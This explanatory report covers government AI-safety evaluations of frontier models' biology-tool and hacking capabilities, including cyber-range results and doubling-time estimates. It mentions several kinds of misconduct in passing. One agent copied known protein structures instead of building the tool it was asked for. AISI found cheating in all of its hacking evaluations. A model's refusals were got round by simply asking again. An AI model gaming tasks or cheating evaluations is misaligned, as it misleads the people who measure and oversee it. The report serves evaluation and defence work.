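Scientists also use specialised AI tools, some of which design proteins or other molecules. Developers sometimes keep a tool's code private, for commercial reasons or to prevent misuse. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black warn in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that coding agents, AI systems that write and run software, could help people get round such restrictions by modifying biological tools or building their own.

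AISI tested this with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In *ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), four coding agents tried to rebuild tools using training data and either the full scientific paper describing the tool or only its abstract. Each agent had 12 hours on one graphics processor and no internet access. The researchers scored each rebuilt tool as a percentage of the original's score on one measure, so 100% means that it matched the original on that measure. Each agent made three attempts at each tool with the abstract and three with the full paper, for a total of 72 attempts across all agents.

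The researchers chose three tools of increasing complexity. The simplest was an unnamed private tool for designing molecules, followed by ProteinMPNN, which proposes a protein sequence to fit a given shape, and RFdiffusion3, which generates new protein structures.

| Tool | What the score measured | Range of the agents' average scores with the full paper | Average cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
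| Private molecule-design tool | Share of outputs that are valid molecules | 99–101% | $12.73 |
| ProteinMPNN | How much of the natural protein sequence it recovers | 77–110% | $19.22 |
| RFdiffusion3 | Share of structures that pass a consistency check | 0–23%, leaving out an agent that copied known structures | $31.24 |

The strongest agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, beat the original ProteinMPNN on the chosen score. The agents knew which score to aim for, and Muthupandiyan and colleagues attribute results above 100% to heavier optimisation for it. They therefore do not conclude that Opus 5 built a better tool.

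All four agents failed the RFdiffusion3 task. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 100%, but it did this by looking up known protein structures instead of building a tool that could generate new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached about 60% in two of its six attempts, but nearly all the structures from those attempts lacked a feature common in natural proteins. The 12-hour time limit may partly explain the failures, since the original RFdiffusion3 training code scored zero when the researchers ran it for that long.

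Some of the agents' success may have come from memory. ProteinMPNN's code has been public since 2022, and an automated check found signs that agents were recalling details of it in 17 of 24 attempts. The check found such signs in only 3 of 24 attempts with the private tool, so the result for that tool is more relevant to developers who hope to protect a tool by withholding its code. But the private tool was the simplest, the maximum score was easy to reach, and a molecule can be chemically valid without doing anything useful or harmful.

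Giving the agents the full paper instead of the abstract raised their average ProteinMPNN score from 84.5% to 92.2% but made no clear difference for the other two tools. A developer who publishes only a summary may therefore gain little protection against copying. However, the agents did not have to find training data, which someone trying to copy a restricted tool might not have.

### Filtering training data

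AISI worked with outside researchers on its October 2026 study of filtering the training data of open-weight protein models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). They compared versions trained on the full data with versions trained without viral proteins.

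In one test, the models predicted how mutations would affect a protein, and the researchers compared the predictions with laboratory measurements. Larger models usually predict better. When all known viral proteins were removed from the training data, going from the smallest model to the largest produced only 36% of the usual improvement on viral proteins, but 99% of it on other proteins. Most of the loss on viral proteins came from one family, the retroviruses, and some other families showed almost none.

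The protection was cheap to remove. Maiwald and colleagues restored nearly all the lost performance by training the filtered models further on the omitted viral proteins. The computing cost rose with model size but was less than $80 even for the largest model. This does not include the cost of collecting the sequences, most of which are public.

Earlier work on language models had made filtering look more durable. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on potentially dangerous biology from the training data, and their models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens. This is far more than it takes to undo the training that makes a model refuse. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100.

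Maiwald and colleagues measured how well models handled viral proteins, and nobody has established how that relates to the ability to cause harm. They also tested only one model design and trained each version once. Their results suggest that control over data could work better than filtering alone. When they removed only some viral families from the training data, the models got worse at those families and stayed about as good at the rest, so a model apparently has to see data on a family to handle it well. Muthupandiyan and colleagues also call for more work on controlling access to data. For viral proteins, such controls would come late, because anyone can already download most of the sequences.

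## Isolated hacking tasks and the length of task models can finish

Hacking skill is easier to score than laboratory skill because a model either finds the hidden text in a capture-the-flag task or does not. Each task tests a few skills, such as breaking weak encryption or exploiting a flaw in a website.

### From school puzzles to expert tasks

In May 2024 AISI gave its five anonymous models 83 public challenges written for high-school students, 12 public challenges for university students, and 10 private ones. AISI counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in three attempts. The best models solved more than half of the school-level challenges. On the university-level challenges, models could sometimes work out what an unfamiliar file did, but they made no progress on any other kind of problem.

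Models may have seen the solutions to public challenges during training. They did about as well on the private challenges, which could not have been in their training data, so memorization probably doesn't explain the results. But there were only ten private challenges, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect from memorization.

By late 2024 AISI had 47 tasks, 32 of them private, and rated each by the experience a human would need to solve it. Someone like a software engineer with little knowledge of security should be able to solve a "technical non-expert" task. An apprentice task requires one to three years of professional experience in security, a practitioner task requires three to ten, and an expert task requires a veteran of the field.

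After joint tests using these tasks, US AISI and UK AISI reported that the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 90% of the 29 non-expert tasks and 36% of the 14 apprentice tasks, with ten attempts at each. The previous version had solved 82% and 29%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had solved 52% and 0%. The upgraded model solved five apprentice tasks, one more than the previous version. On US AISI's own set of 40 public challenges, the upgraded model solved 13 and the best of the other models solved 14.

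AISI's testers also tried helping the model with tasks it had failed. One apprentice-level task involved tampering with cookies, the small files a website uses to recognise its visitors. The model could not write a working attack even after a tester gave it the right strategy and an outline of the code, so it was some way short of solving the task.

A month later, US AISI and UK AISI published their results for o1. In their public summary, o1 solved 36% of the apprentice tasks, and the best of the other models, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 46%. The technical report gives o1's score as 46% in its list of findings but 36% in its detailed results. Sonnet had scored 36% at the same level in the November report. The number of apprentice tasks had since dropped from 14 to 13, and the institutes did not explain the change in Sonnet's score. A ten-point change for the same model is a good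 reason not to rank models on so few tasks.

In the American tests, o1 solved 45% of the 40 challenges, including three in cryptography that no other model solved. The challenges came from competitions whose organisers had recorded how long the first human team took to solve each one. At least one of the five models tested solved every challenge that a team had solved within 11 minutes. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the teams more than 75 minutes.

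Scores rose quickly over the next year. In late 2023, according to the *Trends Report*, models completed apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time. By December 2025 the best models succeeded in 50% of attempts on average. The 2024 scores of 36% and 46% are the shares of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten tries, so comparing them with the 50% understates the improvement.

In 2025, AISI also tested the first model to complete any expert-level task. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) reports that no model could complete such tasks before April 2025, and that Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

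The 73% and the earlier 50% are not directly comparable. AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens per attempt on practitioner and expert tasks, compared with 2.5 million on the easier ones. It also did not state how many expert tasks the 73% covers. In July 2026, AISI used a selection of 70 out of 96 tasks, and only eight of the 70 were at expert level. Still, models went from no successes to success in most attempts within a year, and the choice of tasks can't easily explain so large a change.

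Other testers' simpler challenges are also nearly too easy. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 20 of the company's 22 isolated challenges at least once. On a harder set that uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated "Hard" and none of those rated "Elite".

### How AISI calculates a time horizon

A percentage is hard to interpret without knowing the tasks, and it stops being useful once models solve nearly everything. AISI therefore also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model completes with a stated probability. It adapted the method from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) describes the calculation, which has five steps:

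1. AISI assigns each task a human completion time. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.
2. The model attempts the tasks with a budget of 2.5 million tokens for each, and AISI records how often it succeeds.
3. AISI fits a curve to the results, showing how the model's chance of success falls as the human time rises.
4. The time horizon is the point where the curve passes through the chosen success rate, usually 80%.
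5. AISI repeats this for other models, takes those that were the most capable at the time, and fits an exponential trend to their horizons. The doubling time is how long the trend takes to double.

AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. With 2.5 million tokens per task, it should succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, provided they resemble those in AISI's set. The model itself may take more or less time. The 16-minute figure is also an average, since models fail some tasks that people find quick and easily complete others that people find hard.

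The curve in step 3 is a logistic curve. In its usual form, it treats the logarithm of the odds of success as a straight line:

log-odds of success = *a* − *b* × log₂(human time)

Here *a* reflects the model's overall ability and *b* how sharply its chances fall as tasks get longer. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of task length halves the odds. A model with an 80% horizon of 16 minutes would then have odds of 2 to 1 on a 32-minute task, a 67% chance, and odds of 1 to 1 on a 64-minute task, a 50% chance. Its horizon would be 16 minutes at an 80% threshold but 64 minutes at a 50% threshold, so horizons are comparable only if they use the same threshold.

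### How fast the horizon is growing

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon doubled every eight months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for models since late 2024. At the slower rate, the horizon becomes about 2.8 times as long in a year, so a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes. At the faster rate, it becomes about 5.9 times as long and would grow to about 94 minutes. AISI warns that the trend is neither a forecast nor a fixed law.

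The eight-month and 4.7-month doubling times cover different periods, so the difference between them does not show that progress nearly doubled in speed between November and February. The eight-month trend in the *Trends Report* went back to early 2023, when models could complete only tasks of less than ten minutes. It relied on experts' estimates of how long the tasks would take humans, and AISI called the eight-month figure an upper bound, so the true doubling time could have been shorter. The 4.7-month estimate starts with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Leaving out the slower early period would shorten the estimated doubling time even if the pace of progress had not changed over the winter.

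In May 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both performed well above the two trends. It could not tell whether these results were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

The estimates for these two models are also the least certain. Only six of AISI's tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. When a model hardly ever fails, the results can't show how long tasks must be before it fails often. AISI's upper error bars for both models are therefore very large. A different choice of long tasks could also have lengthened or shortened the horizons.

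The human times add more uncertainty. AISI has only a few timings for the six longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models, and other experts might have been faster or slower. Where AISI used estimates instead of timings, the estimates could be too high or too low. AISI also found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, and some of it could have raised scores.

The token limit and AISI's simple scaffold both lower the scores, so the absolute task lengths are conservative. This does not make the doubling time equally conservative, because a limit that held back old and new models equally would not change the trend. AISI keeps the limit so that it can compare models over time, and because without it, models succeed too often for AISI to calculate a horizon in the usual way.

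To check whether the trend depended too heavily on any one model, AISI left out each model in turn and recalculated the doubling time, which stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This is good evidence that no single model produced the 4.7-month figure. However, the check did not vary the tasks or the human times, and it covered the trend before Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Outside estimates show a similar pace. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, or every four months with Claude Mythos Preview included. Software engineering is broader than hacking but uses related skills. Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, studied hacking directly, with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive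 cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

| Estimate | Kind of task | Period | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, November 2025 | Hacking | From early 2023 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026 | Hacking | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| METR's data, calculated by AISI | Software | From late 2024 | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |
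| Lyptus Research | Hacking | From 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |

Lyptus's two figures come from the same study, which suggests that progress really has sped up. The three organisations' results also agree, so AISI's choice of tasks is unlikely to explain the rapid growth. But the results are not fully independent, because all three organisations use METR's method and would share any flaw in measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human.

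Small differences in doubling time compound. A commentator quoted in Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* gave AISI's estimate as four months, which would mean eightfold growth in a year instead of 5.9-fold. The commentator also described AI's hacking capabilities as doubling, but AISI measures the length of task a model can finish, and a model that can finish tasks twice as long is not necessarily twice as dangerous.

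### Larger token budgets

For years, giving models more tokens did little to raise their hacking scores, because they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. In March 2026, AISI and Irregular found that extra tokens did raise the scores of models released from about November 2025.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes an experiment in which AISI let models use up to 50 million tokens on each task and gave them a tool that condensed their earlier work, so they could keep track of long attempts. Irregular ran a similar test on its own tasks with up to 1,000 turns. Both older and newer models improved with larger budgets, but the newer ones improved more. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million.

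AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Going from 10 million to 20 million tokens therefore helps about as much as going from 20 million to 40 million, which takes twice as many additional tokens. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of two of AISI's simulated networks, found the same relationship, with no sign of a plateau.

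An attacker could easily afford these budgets. A run with AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Testing is expensive mainly because AISI has to run many tasks many times each. Irregular proposed measuring the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This cost is high when the budget for each attempt is too small for the model to finish, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to attempts that have already gone wrong. A sensible attacker would choose the budget that makes the cost per success lowest.

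Better scaffolding can help a model achieve more with the same number of tokens. In an experiment for the *Trends Report*, AISI staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, and the model's success rate on hacking tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved scaffold needed only about 13% as many tokens as an unoptimised one to reach a 25% success rate.

AISI's most recent time horizon estimates, from mid-2026, depend heavily on the token budget. *More compute, more capability* reports a frontier horizon of roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about four hours. Lyptus found a similar effect with a smaller budget increase. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex's 50% horizon rose from 3.1 hours with two million tokens to 10.5 hours with ten million.

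The 14-hour figure is less reliable than the two-hour one. As of May, AISI's longest task would have taken a human 12 hours, so a 14-hour horizon extrapolates beyond the tasks. AISI fitted these horizons with a penalised logistic curve, which discourages extreme values and can give an estimate even when a model rarely fails. A horizon can therefore be calculated at 50 million tokens, but it depends partly on the penalty. The two-hour figure also looks low given Claude Mythos Preview's perfect record on tasks of eight hours or more. Failures on shorter tasks would lower a model's horizon, and AISI may have taken the figure from the trend rather than from a single model.

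A larger token budget also makes progress look faster, because newer models make better use of it. For models from the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI did not convert this into a doubling time, but if the doubling time with the smaller budget were 4.7 months, a 60% steeper trend would shorten it to about 2.9 months. The doubling time therefore depends partly on the budget AISI chooses. The steeper trend covers only one year of models, so it is a weaker basis for judging the long-run pace.

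Longer tasks generally need more tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts them off first. For 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, AISI compared the time each task takes a human with the fewest tokens any model had needed to solve it. The number of tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task twice as long would need between 1.6 and 2 times as many. On AISI's rough scale, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions.

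Individual tasks vary widely around that pattern. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks within 2.5 million tokens, far fewer than the pattern would suggest. Newer models may need fewer tokens for the same work, in which case AISI expects the relationship to shift. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

These findings affect how governments and companies should use test results. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase could move the model above a developer's threshold for stronger protections. AISI now tests leading models with several token budgets and reports how their scores change. If a model's score is still rising at the largest budget, that score is only a lower limit on what the model can do.

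### How far behind open-weight models are

AISI estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model whose scores an open-weight model most closely matches, then counting the months between their releases. In July 2026 it did this with 70 hacking tasks, five attempts at each and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

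The top of AISI's range, seven months, comes from its simulated networks, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* treats this result as weaker evidence because AISI has far fewer networks than isolated tasks. When AISI repeated the comparison on all 96 of its isolated tasks with 50 million tokens, each open-weight model matched the same closed model as before.

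Two other estimates fall within AISI's range of four to seven months. In its own assessment, CAISI (2026) also judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, and Lyptus put open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones. AISI's earlier estimate of six to ten months came from internal tests of models released between January and September 2025. The gap may have narrowed, but the evidence is not strong because the two ranges overlap and the newer one depends on only two models.

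Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to use. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12, at the developers' advertised prices. In the same kind of comparison, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make many more attempts with an open-weight model, which may make up for some of the difference in ability. Safeguards were little obstacle, as DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but AISI got round this by asking again.

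The gap measures how long open-weight models took to catch up with past closed models, so defenders cannot use it to predict when today's best abilities will become freely available. GLM-5.2 came out two months after Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but it matched a model from before their jump in performance. If open-weight developers take longer to reproduce that jump, the gap will widen again. AISI cautions that its results do not predict whether this will happen.

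Some early evidence came from Kimi K3, the next strong open-weight model, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, initially without its weights. A week later, UK AISI and CAISI published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They used ExploitBench, a public set of 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. The model receives a description of a flaw and has to turn the flaw into a working attack, and it can succeed to different degrees. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

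Kimi K3 was still well behind the best closed models. The most serious result on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never achieved it, while the leading models averaged 20 of the 41 flaws. But Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, about three months after Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to do so.

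UK AISI and CAISI called their assessment preliminary. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. They did not convert the results into a lag in months, so the assessment does not update the range of four to seven months.

The comparison also understates how useful Kimi K3 might be to an attacker, because the institutes tested the American closed models with their safeguards switched off, but the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. Moonshot has since released the weights, as TechInformed reported in *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

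## Simulated company networks

A capture-the-flag task tests whether a model can exploit one kind of weakness. An attack on a company usually takes dozens of linked steps across many machines, and according to UK AISI, human experts need many hours, days or weeks to carry one out. The attacker has to decide which machines matter, keep track of what earlier steps revealed, and recover from dead ends. A cyber range tests whether a model can do all this without help. AISI also needed ranges because the best models had begun to solve nearly all of its isolated tasks.

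A model can be reliable at each step and still be unlikely to complete a long chain of them. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps and gets only one try at each. Its chance of completing all 32 is 0.95³², or about 19%. At 98% per step, the chance is about 52%. Models on a range can usually retry a failed step, so their actual chances are higher, but a small gain in reliability can still turn a model that nearly always gets stuck into one that often finishes.

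In 2025, models rarely got past the first flags on the nine-flag range in the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, even as their scores on isolated tasks rose quickly.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

In spring 2026 AISI was using two ranges. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" focuses on operational technology, the computer systems that control physical equipment such as industrial machinery.

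Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, and it did so in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 of the 32 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The seven incomplete Mythos Preview runs must have averaged about 18 steps, a little over halfway. Each run could use up to 100 million tokens. Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens.

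The model did not complete Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

A month later, UK AISI reported results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. It completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. AISI concluded that estimates of what the best models can do may change considerably even without a new model release.

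### What ten attempts can establish

With so few attempts, the share of successes only roughly estimates a model's long-run success rate. The intervals below are calculated from the counts using the exact binomial (Clopper-Pearson) method, which assumes that attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

| Range | Model | Full solutions | 95% interval for the long-run success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
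| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |

The intervals for three and six successes overlap from 26% to 65%. Overlapping intervals do not rule out a real difference, but a direct comparison is also inconclusive. If the two versions of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time (Fisher's exact test, two-sided). The rise from three to six alone is therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better at The Last Ones. GPT-5.5's three successes also do not establish whether it was better or worse than either version.

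Even one full solution in ten attempts shows that a model can complete the range under those conditions, because it is very unlikely to get through 32 steps by luck. For some attackers, one success is enough. A model with a true success rate of 30% has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five tries. A failed try had no consequences on AISI's ranges, but it might alert the defenders at a real company.

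The intervals also account only for random variation between runs. Ten attempts at one network cannot show how a model would do on a different network, even if the results are consistent.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a leap in hacking ability, and sceptics suspected the company was exaggerating. Some pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of hacking tests, and that no catastrophe had followed GPT-5.5's release. The most thorough outside assessment is *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It assesses the ability to find flaws in software separately from the ability to write exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a flaw the attacker already knows about.

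The evidence of a jump in exploit-writing is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests into one index and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

This estimate is only partly independent of AISI, because Epoch AI's index includes AISI's capture-the-flag results and the average number of steps on The Last Ones. The range scores were among the results that did most to put Mythos Preview ahead, but so were the results of three sets of tests from other organisations, including ExploitGym, which has 898 real software flaws. The index leaves out the three completions of Cooling Tower because AISI had not published the average number of steps for them.

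Epoch AI also found a reason for the disagreement about GPT-5.5. Some early comparisons used an internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5. The version that Anthropic gave its partner organisations in April was much stronger. The sceptics had read the published scores correctly, but many of those scores came from the weaker version. Both models were also near the maximum score on several older tests, which hid the difference between them.

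The sceptics' case was stronger on finding flaws. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Mythos Preview reached Anthropic's partners. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. The security start-up AISLE reported that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview.

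Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library that its developers had already scanned with other AI tools. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than those tools. This was a single test on unusually clean software, so Mythos Preview could still be very good at finding flaws, if the earlier tools were too. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated the model as highly as elite security researchers but said it had found no new class of flaw.

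Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype. It thought it was unclear how much the model helped in practice with finding flaws, and that its main advantages there were that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

None of this answered the objection that AISI's ranges were easy targets, with planted weaknesses and no defenders. AISI had itself pointed out the lack of defenders. In April it claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems after someone had gained access to them. It promised harder ranges, including some with active monitoring and real-time responses to an attack.

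### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from its hardest range so far. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security than The Last Ones. Earlier ranges had a known solution, but the designers of this one tried to leave no way in, so a model could succeed only by finding weaknesses they had missed.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network. AISI worked with SpecterOps, an American security company. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises UK organisations on defending their systems, helped review the security design.

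The network belongs to a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes three separate parts for corporate work, management and research, each with its own system of Windows accounts and permissions. The defences included a dedicated computer for administrators' most sensitive work, signed or encrypted traffic inside the network, and endpoint protection software, which guards individual machines against malicious activity.

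Each model started on a machine that was connected but had no account on the network. AISI told the models to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the network's research part and gave them no other guidance.

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
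| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also began a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

These counts are much more decisive than those from The Last Ones. By the same binomial method, 12 successes in 12 runs imply a long-run success rate of at least 74% on this network, and 11 in 11 imply at least 72%. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap between the two Astra models and GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens, less than AISI had allowed for each run of The Last Ones in April, so success did not depend on an unusually large token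 budget.

The models also formed hypotheses about the defences, tested them with experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges and took it as a sign of stronger independent problem-solving.

### The conditions of the test

AISI switched off the models' hacking safeguards, so the results show what the models can do without them. Members of the public using the released versions would encounter refusals and blocks.

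The network had automatic endpoint protection, but no people or AI systems responded to signs of an intrusion while the models attacked it. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs took more than 15 hours and the quickest took more than five, so an alert security team might have had time to step in. The test could not show whether such a team would have noticed the attack.

A mistake in the router's configuration also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines meant to block them. The results therefore don't show whether the models could have got through that outer layer. Even with this advantage, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range. Real networks contain configuration mistakes too, but AISI had not intended this one to be part of the test.

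Some protections were weaker than on a well-run network. AISI turned off a group of Windows security features because they did not work well in the simulation. The machines had only the security updates available before September 2026, so they were more than two months out of date when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

The network also differed from most companies' networks in ways whose effect is harder to judge. It was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services to manage accounts and security. It had none of the old, half-forgotten systems that build up in a real company and often give an attacker an easier way in. It also had no real users, who could have fallen for a trick or noticed something odd.

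In other respects the test may understate the danger. AISI thought the models might do better with an improved scaffold, more money to spend or a person guiding them. It also did not test how much the models would help someone carrying out their own attack.

### Which objections the harder range answered

Two models solved Zero Energy, a network that specialists had spent months securing, in every run that finished. This largely answers the complaint that models succeed only because AISI plants weaknesses for them to find. An outside test also found a sharp rise in ability between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. Irregular reported that, in real products, Astra found and exploited several zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) that Sol had not identified, including some in widely used software and mobile devices. Astra's success therefore does not depend on a peculiarity of AISI's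 network.

Zero Energy had many of the protections that security specialists recommend, with gaps that AISI acknowledged, so the objection that the targets lacked security measures is weaker than it was but still applies in part. The test did less to answer the complaint that models in AISI's tests start from inside the network. The models had no account, but the router error let them skip part of the work of getting in.

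Zero Energy barely addresses the lack of active defenders, which is now the most important objection. The security company Alias Robotics has some evidence that a reactive defence can make a large difference. *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* reports that, in the company's own experiments, AI attackers' success rates fell to between 0% and 55% when an automated defender changed the network's rules during the attack. The company promotes its own AI security tools and has an interest in this result, and a 55% success rate would still be alarming. But the experiments tested the condition that AISI left out. Until AISI runs the two Astra models against an active defender, their perfect record applies only to networks where nobody responds.

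AISI reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models and said it expected to test other companies' models later. The results show how far the best models had progressed by November, but not how large the jump in April was, so they do not settle the argument about Claude Mythos Preview either.

### What the NCSC concluded

The NCSC treated Zero Energy as evidence about real networks despite these limits. It wrote in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", as KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reported, and advised organisations to expose less of their systems to the internet and to install security updates within hours. According to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened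 test network*, the NCSC thinks a risk assessment from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date. fromIT, which sells security services, noted that none of the advice was new and that the NCSC mainly wanted organisations to act on it faster.

The advice is reasonable even if an active defence would have stopped the models. An organisation that assessed its risks in 2025 may have assumed that only a skilled team could get through a well-secured network. That assumption is hard to justify when a model can do so for $168, at least where nobody responds to the attack. Exposing fewer systems and updating them quickly also help against human attackers, so an organisation loses little by following the advice if the test exaggerates the threat. Fast updates would not protect against every flaw, though, since models can now find some that have no update yet.

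The attacks the NCSC has seen so far look much more ordinary than Zero Energy. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing security updates at record rates in September, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expected AI-enabled attacks to grow because defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers.

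By late November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*. The agency said none of the weaknesses involved were new. The attackers combined widely available hacking software with cheap open models or with access bought from unauthorised resellers. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, and left organisations that had neglected basic security less room for error.

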